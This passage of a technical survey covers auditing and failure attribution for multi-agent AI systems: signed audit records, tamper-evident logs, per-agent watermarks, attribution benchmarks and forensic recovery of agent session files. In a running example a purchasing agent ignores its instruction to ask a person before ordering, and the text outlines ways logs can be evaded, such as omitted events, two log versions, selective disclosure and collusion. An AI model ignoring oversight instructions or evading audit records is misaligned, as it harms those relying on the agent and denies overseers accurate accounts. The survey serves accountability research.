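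The skills listed on an agent's card are also self-reported. A signature on the card confirms who published it, but not that the agent has those skills.

These findings concern the specification, so a particular product may have extra protections. Two companies could agree to attach a signed delegation chain to their A2A messages, but the chain would end at the first agent that didn't support it. Lotfi and colleagues reported their two most severe findings to the project's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

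### A proposed audit architecture

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a proposal for records that different organisations could join together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

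In the draft's design, users, agents and outside services each record their own part. An auditing service stores the records and can strengthen them as evidence. An auditor compares the records with what the user wanted and what the agents had permission to do. The draft's first version, from May 2026, defines four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | Example in the stock order |
|---|---|---|
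| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and dialogue between agents | The purchasing manager sets the reorder rule |
| Action | An effect, at the boundary where it happened | The supplier's system creates an order for 360 units |
| Delegation | Who gave what authority to whom, and its limits | The purchasing agent lets a sub-agent order from one supplier |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions | The manager withdraws the agent's budget |

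The last type matters because permissions change while agents work. If the manager withdrew the budget on the day of the order, an auditor could use these records to work out whether the agent still had the budget when it sent the order.

The records connect through a shared audit context, which travels with each request in a token or header. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to the event that led to the current one, and the delegation chain. W3C's Trace Context could provide the basis, and the draft would add identity, delegation and permissions. An auditor joins the records afterwards by matching identifiers, as no central program joins them when they arrive.

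For the stock order, the references would lead from the supplier's new order to the purchasing agent's request, and from there to the manager's rule. Like ordinary traces, they would not lead to the stock agent's separate run.

#### Attestation and transparency logs

The draft offers two optional ways to make a record more credible. One is attestation, which concerns where the record came from. In its simplest form, an agent signs its own record. In a stronger form, remote attestation, the machine supplies evidence of what software it was running, and a separate verifier checks it. The supplier could then confirm that the buyer's order record came from an approved version of the recording program.

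A transparency log is an append-only list used to establish whether the record existed at a given time. Preferably, someone other than the company being audited runs it. The company submits a signed statement, and the log returns a receipt that ties the statement to a position in the list. The company can't later deny that the record existed or claim that it read differently. The draft relies on SCITT, an IETF design for such logs.

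Neither method ensures that the recorded information is true. An approved program could accurately log that the purchasing agent read a count of 40 units, and obtain a receipt for the entry, even though Bay 7 held 400.

The draft also allows each agent to send its records to the other's store over their existing connection. The buyer and the supplier would then each hold copies made at the time of the order, so if one company later edited its records, they would no longer match the other's copies. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this option requires more trust in each store's operator than an independent store would.

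Their May version acknowledges that the design doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or when everyone involved colludes. For example, if the supplier's agent never logged the carrier booking, there would be no record for a shared identifier to recover.

The proposal is far from being a standard. It is an individual draft, which means that no IETF group has adopted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz replaced the May version on 7 September 2026, and the new version expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. On 6 July, the IETF declined a request for a session on forming a working group, according to the proposal's history in Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

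### Hash chains, Merkle trees and public anchors

Even if the buyer's log is well organised, the supplier may suspect that someone rewrote it after the dispute began. For *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that lets outsiders detect such changes.

Each event has fields for the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields hold the agent that requested the work and the data and code versions used to do it. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts forbid logging it. It converts each event to a standard sequence of bytes, so identical content always gives the same hash.

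The first layer of protection is an ordinary hash chain. If H is the hash function and eᵢ is the record of event i, each record contains

prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁).

The second layer is a Merkle tree, which lets the buyer prove that one event is in the log without handing over the rest. Suppose a batch has four events, a, b, c and d. The recorder hashes each event, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

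```
        root = H(ab, cd)
         /            \
   ab = H(a, b)    cd = H(c, d)
    /      \         /      \
  H(a)    H(b)     H(c)    H(d)
```

If event c is the order, the buyer gives the supplier the record of c together with H(d) and ab. The supplier hashes c, combines the result with H(d) to get cd, and combines that with ab to get the root. A different record would produce a different root. The proof grows slowly with batch size. For a batch of 100 events, it needs seven hashes instead of 99.

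The recorder then joins the batches. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, it computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁),

where ∥ means placing one value after the other. Removing a whole batch would break this second chain.

Finally, the recorder publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. Each Rₜ is 32 bytes long and reveals no event content. To check the order, the supplier recomputes Mₜ from the proof, combines it with the previous batch's published value and compares the result with the published Rₜ.

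#### Cost and tampering tests

The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging of the same events took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper presents the full 48 microseconds as added delay. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was also signing a batch for publication, which a live system could do in the background.

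Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both prices are estimates, because Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering before publication. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds. A batch of 10 cuts that to 10 seconds and raises the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

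To test detection, they made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how many of these changes they detected.

| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With public anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

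The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. Two versions of a log are harder to detect because each is internally consistent. The buyer could show one version to the supplier and the other to an auditor, and only comparison with a previously published value would expose the false one.

Almost all of this evidence comes from synthetic events. The 38 real events came from five coding tasks and were used only to check how much time and storage the record-keeping took. The detection results follow from how hashes work, so they would probably hold on real logs too. The results on searching the log are less reliable, because Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failure and chose the query themselves. In that test, a lookup in the structured fields found the one relevant safety check, while a text search returned 79 matches.

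#### Events that never reach the recorder

Like other hash-chained logs, Agent Flight Recorder doesn't guarantee that its log contains every event, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. The chain of batches can expose a missing batch, but not an event that the operator left out of a batch before sealing it.

An intruder who controls the machine can also write false events from then on, and the recorder will protect them just as it protects true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest remote attestation of the program through which all tool calls pass, which would let an outsider check that nobody had replaced it, but they haven't built this.

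The supplier's own record of the order provides a check on the buyer's log. If the log omits an order that the supplier received, the two companies will find the omission when they compare records. No other company has a record of the stock agent's edit, because nobody outside the company took part in it.

### Choosing where to anchor

A public blockchain is one of several places to register a log's hashes. A timestamping service, which is cheap and simple, signs a hash together with the time. The service doesn't normally publish what it has signed, so the buyer could get timestamps for two versions of its log and show only the one that suits it. A transparency log makes this harder because anyone with access can look for a second version. Its operator could still show different lists to different people, so the May version of the IETF draft suggests registering records with several logs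 and checking that they agree.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets the parties avoid agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This advantage is limited, because the supplier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the buyer's recorder. Otherwise, the buyer could publish a second history from another account. The supplier also needs the event and its proof, which the blockchain doesn't store. If the buyer loses them or refuses to hand them over, the supplier can tell from the published value only that some log existed.

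The paper compares these options by argument and doesn't measure the alternatives. According to the paper, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor. For example, a buyer and supplier with a regular contract can name a log in it. A public blockchain makes more sense when agents deal with companies they have never met.

### Disclosure and confidentiality

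Evidence about the order can reveal more than the dispute requires. The purchasing agent's prompt might include the company's stock levels, its budget and prices from rival suppliers, and the supplier could use any of these in its next negotiation.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key. The operator derives a key for each batch from one master secret, then a key for each event from the batch key. In a dispute, the buyer can hand over only the key for the order event, and the supplier can decrypt that event and check it against the published hash. But if a court orders the buyer to hand over the batch key, every event in the batch becomes readable.

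When the buyer shares individual events, it can also choose which ones to include. It could disclose the order and withhold the stock agent's edit, and the supplier could still verify everything it received. Li and Xia propose that a redacted copy should list what the buyer left out, so that the supplier can ask for more or decide that the evidence is insufficient. But the buyer can leave items off that list too.

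Information also leaks while agents are still working. The May version of the IETF draft warns that the audit context reveals roughly how large a workflow is, how its steps connect and which agents took part before the request crossed the boundary. A few months of orders might show the supplier how the buyer's purchasing department operates. The draft suggests replacing the delegation chain with an opaque code at the boundary and keeping the key to it on the buyer's side. This protects the buyer, but the supplier needs the buyer's cooperation to find out who was behind an order, which may be hardest to get during a dispute. The open questions listed by Surapani and colleagues include how much of the chain to expose and whose evidence should decide liability.

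### A reference model for evidence between organisations

Li and Xia set out how two organisations could keep evidence about one action without merging their logs. They limit the model to claims that meet three conditions:

- the claim depends on evidence or authority from more than one organisation
- someone has to rely on it without simply accepting the word of whoever made it
- it must remain possible to check after a failure, a withdrawn permission or a dispute

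The claim that the purchasing agent had authority to order 360 units meets all three conditions, but the claim that the stock agent followed the buyer's internal rules does not, because the buyer can settle it alone.

For a claim that qualifies, the organisations create what Li and Xia call a trust-evidence envelope. It starts with a fixed description of the action, the parties and the purpose of the evidence. Each party then adds signed statements about what it authorised, decided or observed, and no party can overwrite another's statements. A correction is a new statement that refers to the old one.

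Suppose the buyer claims it cancelled the order before the supplier's agent booked the carrier, but the supplier's log shows the booking first. Both statements would stay in the envelope, along with a challenge that lists the disputed entries, the grounds and the remedy the buyer wants. Neither company's clock can prove which came first, but a booking receipt from the carrier might. If the conflict remains, it goes to an adjudicator the companies named beforehand.

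Before the first order, the companies have to agree whose signatures count, which policies apply, how to check whether a permission was valid when it was used, and what an agent should do when a checking service is unavailable. That is a lot to negotiate over a $150 carrier fee, but it could be reasonable for companies whose agents trade every day.

Li and Xia warn that a well-formed, signed envelope can make false evidence from a compromised system more credible. They also built no prototype of the model and only worked through three scenarios on paper, so nobody yet knows whether companies could operate it at a tolerable cost.

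### Attribution from text alone

Sometimes the supplier sends the buyer no logs. Its confirmation email might combine text from a sales agent, a delivery agent and a legal agent without naming them. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote each part.

The method adds a hidden statistical signal to text as an agent writes it. Each agent uses its own secret key to slightly raise the scores of some possible next tokens and lower others. Which tokens it favours also depends on the preceding words, so the pattern keeps changing and is hard to notice.

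An auditor who holds all the keys can test the finished text against each one. If xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern, the auditor calculates the average over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1.

The average is close to zero for the wrong key and positive for the right one. The auditor slides the window along the text, marks a boundary where the leading agent changes, and assigns each section to the agent with the strongest signal.

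With four to six agents and a window of 64 tokens, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given the text but no keys assigned at most 32% correctly. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, achieved 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from having any signal at all. The signal caused no significant loss of accuracy in a test of 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems.

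Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agent had caused each failure. The model was right in at most 4.2% of cases without the signals and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them. With the original names, it was right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript. The signals restored about half of the accuracy lost by removing the names, but the model was still wrong in at least three-quarters of cases.

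Ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and replacing a tenth of the sections with text that had no signal reduced it by 5.6. In both tests, the auditor knew where each agent's sections began and ended, so the losses could be larger in practice. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Their method assumes that every agent cooperates. To use it in a dispute, the supplier would need to have added the signals before anything went wrong, and would then have to let an auditor use its keys. The operator also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which a company using another firm's hosted model may not have.

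The method attributes passages of text, not changes to data. The purchasing agent's order might be just a product code and the number 360, which is far shorter than 64 tokens. The stock agent's mistake was a single number in a database.

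## How the agent responsible for a failure is identified

Even if the buying company has a complete log of the stock error, including the stock agent's edit, the purchasing agent's prompt and the order, somebody still has to work out which agent and which step caused the order. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually test a method on logs of failed tasks in which people have already marked the responsible agent and step.

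### The decisive step

Much of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i, t) be the same run with a correct action in place of agent i's mistake at step t. Everything before step t stays as it was, and everything afterwards follows from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

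Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

A run can contain several mistakes, any one of which, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The decisive step is the earliest of these.

The stock error has four steps:

1. The stock agent changes 400 to 40.
2. The employee changes the location to Bay 7.
3. The purchasing agent reads 40 and orders 360 units.
4. The supplier's agent accepts the order and books a carrier.

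The decisive step is step 1, because no order goes out if the stock agent leaves the 400 unchanged. The employee made no mistake, and neither did the purchasing agent if its only job was to apply the reorder rule to the recorded number.

Suppose the purchasing agent also had instructions to ask a person before acting on any drop of more than half. It ignored them, so step 3 is a mistake too, and correcting it would also have prevented the order. The earliest decisive mistake is still the stock agent's. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, the paper treats the run as recoverable until that agent missed it. By this definition, the purchasing agent is responsible.

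Both answers are defensible. Correcting the stock agent would remove this error at its source, while a working check at step 3 would stop any false drop, whoever entered it. The purchasing manager could arguably be held responsible too, because the manager set the reorder rule before step 1, and a rule with a built-in check would have prevented the order. The log doesn't show whether leaving out that check was a mistake.

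These definitions also assume all the steps are in one ordered log. The stock agent and the purchasing agent worked in separate runs, so somebody has to join their logs first. A method that received only the purchasing agent's log could not identify the stock agent.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each task, generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks were everyday research questions that required tools such as a web browser.

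Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent and one step, explained the choice and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having a language model read the logs. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step. On Magentic-One's longer logs, none found the right step more than 8.8% of the time. Later methods, including some from the same year, do much better on the same logs, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

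### Three benchmarks from 2026

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that, for this reason, a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. It includes each agent's full input and configuration, and a working copy of the system for reruns.

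A model that could search the full traces named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and configuration, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Similarly, in the stock error, a log of outputs alone would contain the order for 360 units but not the 40 in the prompt, so the purchasing agent might seem to have invented the quantity.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, step-level accuracy was 8% for failures that began early and 52% for those that began late. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, by which time the log also contains many of its consequences.

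MP-Bench, introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs, and the benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them. A method being tested also ranks the steps, and it is scored from 0 to 1, mostly on whether it puts the steps marked by the most experts at the top.

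Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs and 0.79 on the shorter logs from generated teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Each model answered three times, and the benchmark combined the three answers. Combining one answer from each of three different models worked better, with top scores of 0.50 and 0.82.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer runs. It contains 1,140 failed runs in coding, travel planning, web use and other tasks, with an average of 156 steps. In each run, annotators looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that nobody repaired before the run ended. If an agent faithfully carried out a faulty instruction, they chose the step that gave the instruction. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed the chosen step.

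### A model reads the log

The simplest method gives a language model the failed task and its log and asks which agent and step were responsible. Who&When tested three versions:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and answers.
- **Step by step:** the model receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this with smaller pieces until one step remains.

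On Magentic-One's logs, these three methods used an average of about 22,000, 88,000 and 35,000 tokens per case, respectively. All three depend on the model detecting a mistake from text. In the stock error, the entry "quantity changed to 40" looks ordinary, and only counting the items on the shelf shows that it was wrong.

Long logs need more preparation. In RCTA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with LongRCA Bench, a model summarises each segment of the log and proposes suspect steps. The software then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions behind them. A final model call determines whether the error was already in the instructions or arose while an agent carried them out. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the best of five other methods.

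### CHIEF builds a causal graph

In a flat log, an agent's mistake appears next to steps that had nothing to do with it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents CHIEF, a four-stage method that has a model reorganise the log before looking for the cause.

1. The model divides the run into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar tasks as examples. It sorts each agent's behaviour into observations, thoughts, actions and results, and links steps where one used another's output.
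2. For each subtask, the model writes down its goal, what it needed from earlier subtasks, the evidence to check and what would count as success.
3. Working backwards from the end, the model compares each subtask with those criteria. Where one fails, it looks for the agents and then the steps that went wrong.
4. The model decides whether each suspect step made the error or inherited it. It follows inherited errors back to the step where good input first became bad output, and drops any error that an agent later corrected.

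In a joined log of the stock error, the purchasing agent would have calculated correctly from a bad input, so CHIEF should pass over it and trace the 40 back to the stock agent. But the model would need to detect that 40 was false. It could also invent a link, which would cause errors in every later stage.

CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per case on Magentic-One's logs, far fewer than the 432,000 used by FAMAS, which reruns the whole failed task repeatedly and compares the runs statistically. CHIEF saves tokens by never rerunning anything, so what Wang and colleagues call counterfactual attribution is the model's judgement about what would have happened. The worked examples come from the two collections that supplied Who&When's tasks, though never from the task under examination, so CHIEF may do less well on unfamiliar work.

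### AgenTracer changes a step and reruns the rest

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the decisive-step definition. A model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. It proposes a small correction to the first step, without giving away the whole solution, and the system reruns everything after that step. If the task still fails, the system restores the original first step and tries correcting the second. It stops at the first correction that leads to success and labels the corrected step as decisive.

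The search can take a lot of computation. If a run has 30 steps and step 20 is the decisive one, the system reruns 29 steps after the first correction, 28 after the second and so on, for a total of 390. The search also needs a known correct result and a copy of the environment where reruns can do no harm, such as one with a simulated ordering tool.

The published procedure can also identify the wrong step by chance, because agents behave differently from run to run and it reruns the task only once for each correction. It starts with the earliest step and stops at the first success, so if a rerun happened to succeed after a harmless early step was corrected, the procedure would wrongly identify that step as the cause of the failure.

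Zhang and colleagues also inserted faults into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labelled failures, called TracerTraj, and the team used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model reads a log once without rerunning anything, so most of the computation happens before an investigation begins. Giving its diagnoses to other multi-agent systems as feedback improved their task performance by 4.8% to 14.2%.

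### What makes a rerun good evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person or model can't tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They recommend restoring the system to its state at the suspect step and continuing the run in two copies, one with only the suspected cause changed and one with nothing changed. The unchanged copy is used to check that the restored system behaves like the original.

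Their test shows why the unchanged copy matters. They saved 24 states of a system whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final task results never differed, so comparing only successes and failures would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured how often such differences would change what a model does.

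*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with chance by sampling a step repeatedly and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Where causes interact, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every possible order of correcting the steps. In the version of the stock error where the purchasing agent also ignored its instructions, correcting either agent prevents the purchase, so the first correction gets all the credit and the second gets none. Averaging over both orders gives each agent a share of one half. The method has so far passed tests only on synthetic examples with known causes.

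### The best results so far

| Benchmark | Method and model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| TraceElephant | Trace search with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
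| LongRCA Bench, 200-run sample | RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200-run sample | RCTA, Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon, trained for the task | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The Who&When and TraceElephant figures come from tests in which the method was given the correct answer to the failed task, which an operator investigating a real failure may not have. Without that answer, step-level accuracy fell to 45.6% for CHIEF on the generated teams and to 27.6% on TraceElephant. Newer models than those tested are now available and might well score higher.

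ASCon (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is a trained classifier that combines information about each step with information about the agent that took it. It identified the step responsible for a failure more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (32.7% of cases) and Gemini-3.1-Flash (23.3%) did on the same test. Its lead may partly come from having trained on examples similar to the failures that AgenTracer's software creates.

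### Tracing an action when nothing failed

An auditor may want to know the basis for an order even if it was correct, but without a failure there is no decisive step to find. An action can also have several bases. The manager's reorder rule permitted the purchasing agent to order, and the number 360 came from the recorded quantity of 40.

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), a method receives the log, the action and an auditor's question, and must return the source and the later steps that connect it to the action. The paper's benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions about which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour.

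Their method works without access to the model that took the action. A small open model compares that action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question, such as an order with no stated quantity. The software calculates how sensitive the choice is to each token i in the log, then gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

wᵢ = aᵢ · exp(Rᵢ / c).

Here aᵢ is the sensitivity, Rᵢ is the similarity to the question and c controls how much the similarity matters. Adding up the scores within each step and adjusting for length gives a ranking of the steps. This takes two or three seconds per question. Removing one step at a time to see what changes takes about 10 to 13 seconds with the same small models.

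In the full system, three small models each rank the steps. If they disagree about the top step, a larger model chooses among their leading candidates. The system found the right source for 64.5% of questions and was about 30% faster than the fastest large model that read the whole log. The most accurate of those large models found the right source for 60.4%.

Liu and colleagues say that the result is the visible basis for an action, not proof of what happened inside the model that took it. If the purchasing agent ordered 360 units every month regardless of stock, the method might still trace the quantity to the 40.

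### Weak models or badly posed labels

In and colleagues argue that low scores on earlier benchmarks come mainly from grading models against a single answer when several are reasonable. Their three experts' labels support this. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, while 56.1% had a single vote. When two LongRCA Bench annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time.

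But disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. RCTA came within five steps of the reference answer in 37.4% of LongRCA runs, while pairs of annotators came that close to each other in 50.3% of comparisons. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from 294 of the runs and two experts settled disagreements before fixing the final labels. RCTA's 51.1% for naming the right agent is also only about 11 points above the 40.3% achieved by always choosing the agent most often at fault in each type of task.

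The claim by In and colleagues that models already have sufficient ability therefore goes too far. They changed the scoring method and let models answer several times, so their scores can't be compared directly with step-level accuracy. A score of 0.44 on the longer logs also leaves plenty of room for improvement. TraceElephant showed that missing information accounts for another part of the problem, but most decisive steps went unfound even with complete traces.

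Researchers can avoid human disagreement about what caused a failure by creating failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 labelled failures. But the insertion can leave clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one group of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the logs, was right 58.8% of the time.

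Models trained on those runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. The trained models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped rather than to find mistakes. Xu and Gao didn't audit TracerTraj, so it is unknown whether similar clues help ASCon.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer-service agents and searched each failed run for a database change that made the correct final state unreachable. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible. By convention, the label for such a failure goes on the point where the agent gave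 up, usually near the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the test set. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

An operator can reasonably use these methods to produce a short list of suspect agents, then test each one with reruns where the system can be rerun.

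## What forensic investigations of agents can reconstruct

In the failure benchmarks, an investigator has a log and knows that a task failed. After a real incident, the investigator may have only a symptom, such as an unexplained order, and whatever the software happened to save.

### Working backward from a symptom

The basic method is older than AI agents. BackTracker, which two researchers at the University of Michigan built in 2003, logs events in which one object on a computer affects another, such as a process writing a file. When an administrator finds a symptom, the software builds a graph of what could have caused it by reading the log from the newest event to the oldest. If an event could have affected an object already in the graph before that object's cut-off time, the software adds the event's source to the graph, with the time of the event as the source's cut-off.

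Suppose the stock record were a file, and the purchasing agent wrote its order to another file:

```
10:02  stock agent writes the stock file
10:04  employee writes the stock file
10:06  purchasing agent reads the stock file
10:07  stock agent writes the stock file again
10:08  purchasing agent writes the order
```

The software starts from the order and adds the purchasing agent, then the stock file with a cut-off of 10:06, then the employee and the stock agent. It leaves out the write at 10:07, which came too late to affect the order. Like the PROV graph, the result includes the employee, whose change had no effect on the order.

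The researchers tested BackTracker on a machine they had left open to attackers. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing backward from an altered login program reduced these to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still far too many to read. Filters reduced the graph to 24 objects and 28 events. One filter removed four files, such as the command history, that linked each login to all earlier ones because nearly every session touched them. Such a filter can also hide a real step in an attack.

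Long-running programs are harder to trace. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who kept an email program and a web browser open. In 29 minutes, the user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which contained a link to a malicious program that the browser then downloaded. The administrator later traced the program to the browser, but any of the browser's more than 200 network connections could have been the source. Timing didn't help, because the connection closest to the download was to Google.

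When a process with n inputs and m outputs is treated as a single node, there can be up to n × m links between its inputs and outputs. This is called dependence explosion, and CamFlow has the same problem when agents share a database.

Lee and colleagues reduce the number of links by splitting a process into units, one for each pass through its main loop. Most long-running programs have such a loop, and each pass handles one email, request or click. All 94 programs they examined had one. Their tool, BEEP, logs where each pass begins and ends, and which passes send data to others. In the email case, it reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and kept the path from the phishing email to the malicious program. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

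An agent also runs in a loop, but splitting it up would probably help less, because each model call normally repeats the earlier conversation. If the purchasing agent had checked 50 products before placing the order, all 50 records would be real inputs to that decision. The split would separate this session from others, but an investigator would still need to know what the 50 records contained to choose among them.

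### What OpenClaw saves

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram and can run commands, edit files and send emails. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out what an investigator could learn from that machine's disk.

Researchers read an agent's source code to find where the software might store data, then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They carried out one action at a time, from installation to conversations with the agent, and saved an image of the disk after each. By comparing consecutive images, they identified the files that each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They then checked the contents of those files against what they had typed. An investigator with a seized disk can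 use the resulting catalogue of files without repeating the experiment.

The richest source is the session file, which holds the full history of a conversation. Each tool call has an identifier that also appears on its result, so an investigator can match the two even if other entries come between them. The file records the arguments of each call, any error and the time of the result. A message sent through Telegram also includes the sender's name and account number.

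If the stock record were a text file and the stock agent ran on OpenClaw, its session file could contain both the read that returned 400 and the edit that wrote 40. The investigator would then know who made the change and which value to restore. But if the employee opened the record in an editor and changed the location, no session file would contain that change, because it didn't go through one of the agent's tools.

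OpenClaw keeps the conversation file when a session is deleted. It adds ".deleted" and the time to the file's name and removes the session from its index. It also keeps backups of its settings, which an investigator can use to estimate which model and permissions were in force on a given day.

#### Linking a sub-agent to its parent

When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the agent's session file records the call, including the task and the new session's identifier. The session index may also name the parent in a field called `spawnedBy`. An investigator can use either link to connect the two conversations. Even if OpenClaw removes the sub-agent from the index when the task finishes, the sub-agent's own session file often stays on disk.

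The sub-agent's session file labels the parent's instruction as a message from the "user", just as it would a message from a person. Without these links, an investigator reading that file could blame a human for an instruction that an agent wrote.

Investigators need to take the same care with scheduled tasks, because an agent may act at three in the morning on a recurring task that someone set up weeks earlier. OpenClaw stores the schedule and the history of each run separately, so an investigator can check whether an action without a recent request came from a schedule.

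### What OpenClaw doesn't save

#### The exact context

For each model call, OpenClaw assembles a prompt from the conversation, files about the agent's role, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, but it doesn't keep the prompt. The session index sometimes lists the files used, but may cover only the latest call. Investigators therefore have to estimate the prompt from files that may have changed since. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older messages in the prompt with a summary.

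This gap affects who is responsible for the stock error. The purchasing agent made a mistake by ordering if it already had instructions to ask a person about any drop of more than half, but not if somebody added those instructions the next day. The current instruction file would look the same in both cases, and there might be no old backup or earlier read of the file to compare it with.

#### The model's reasoning

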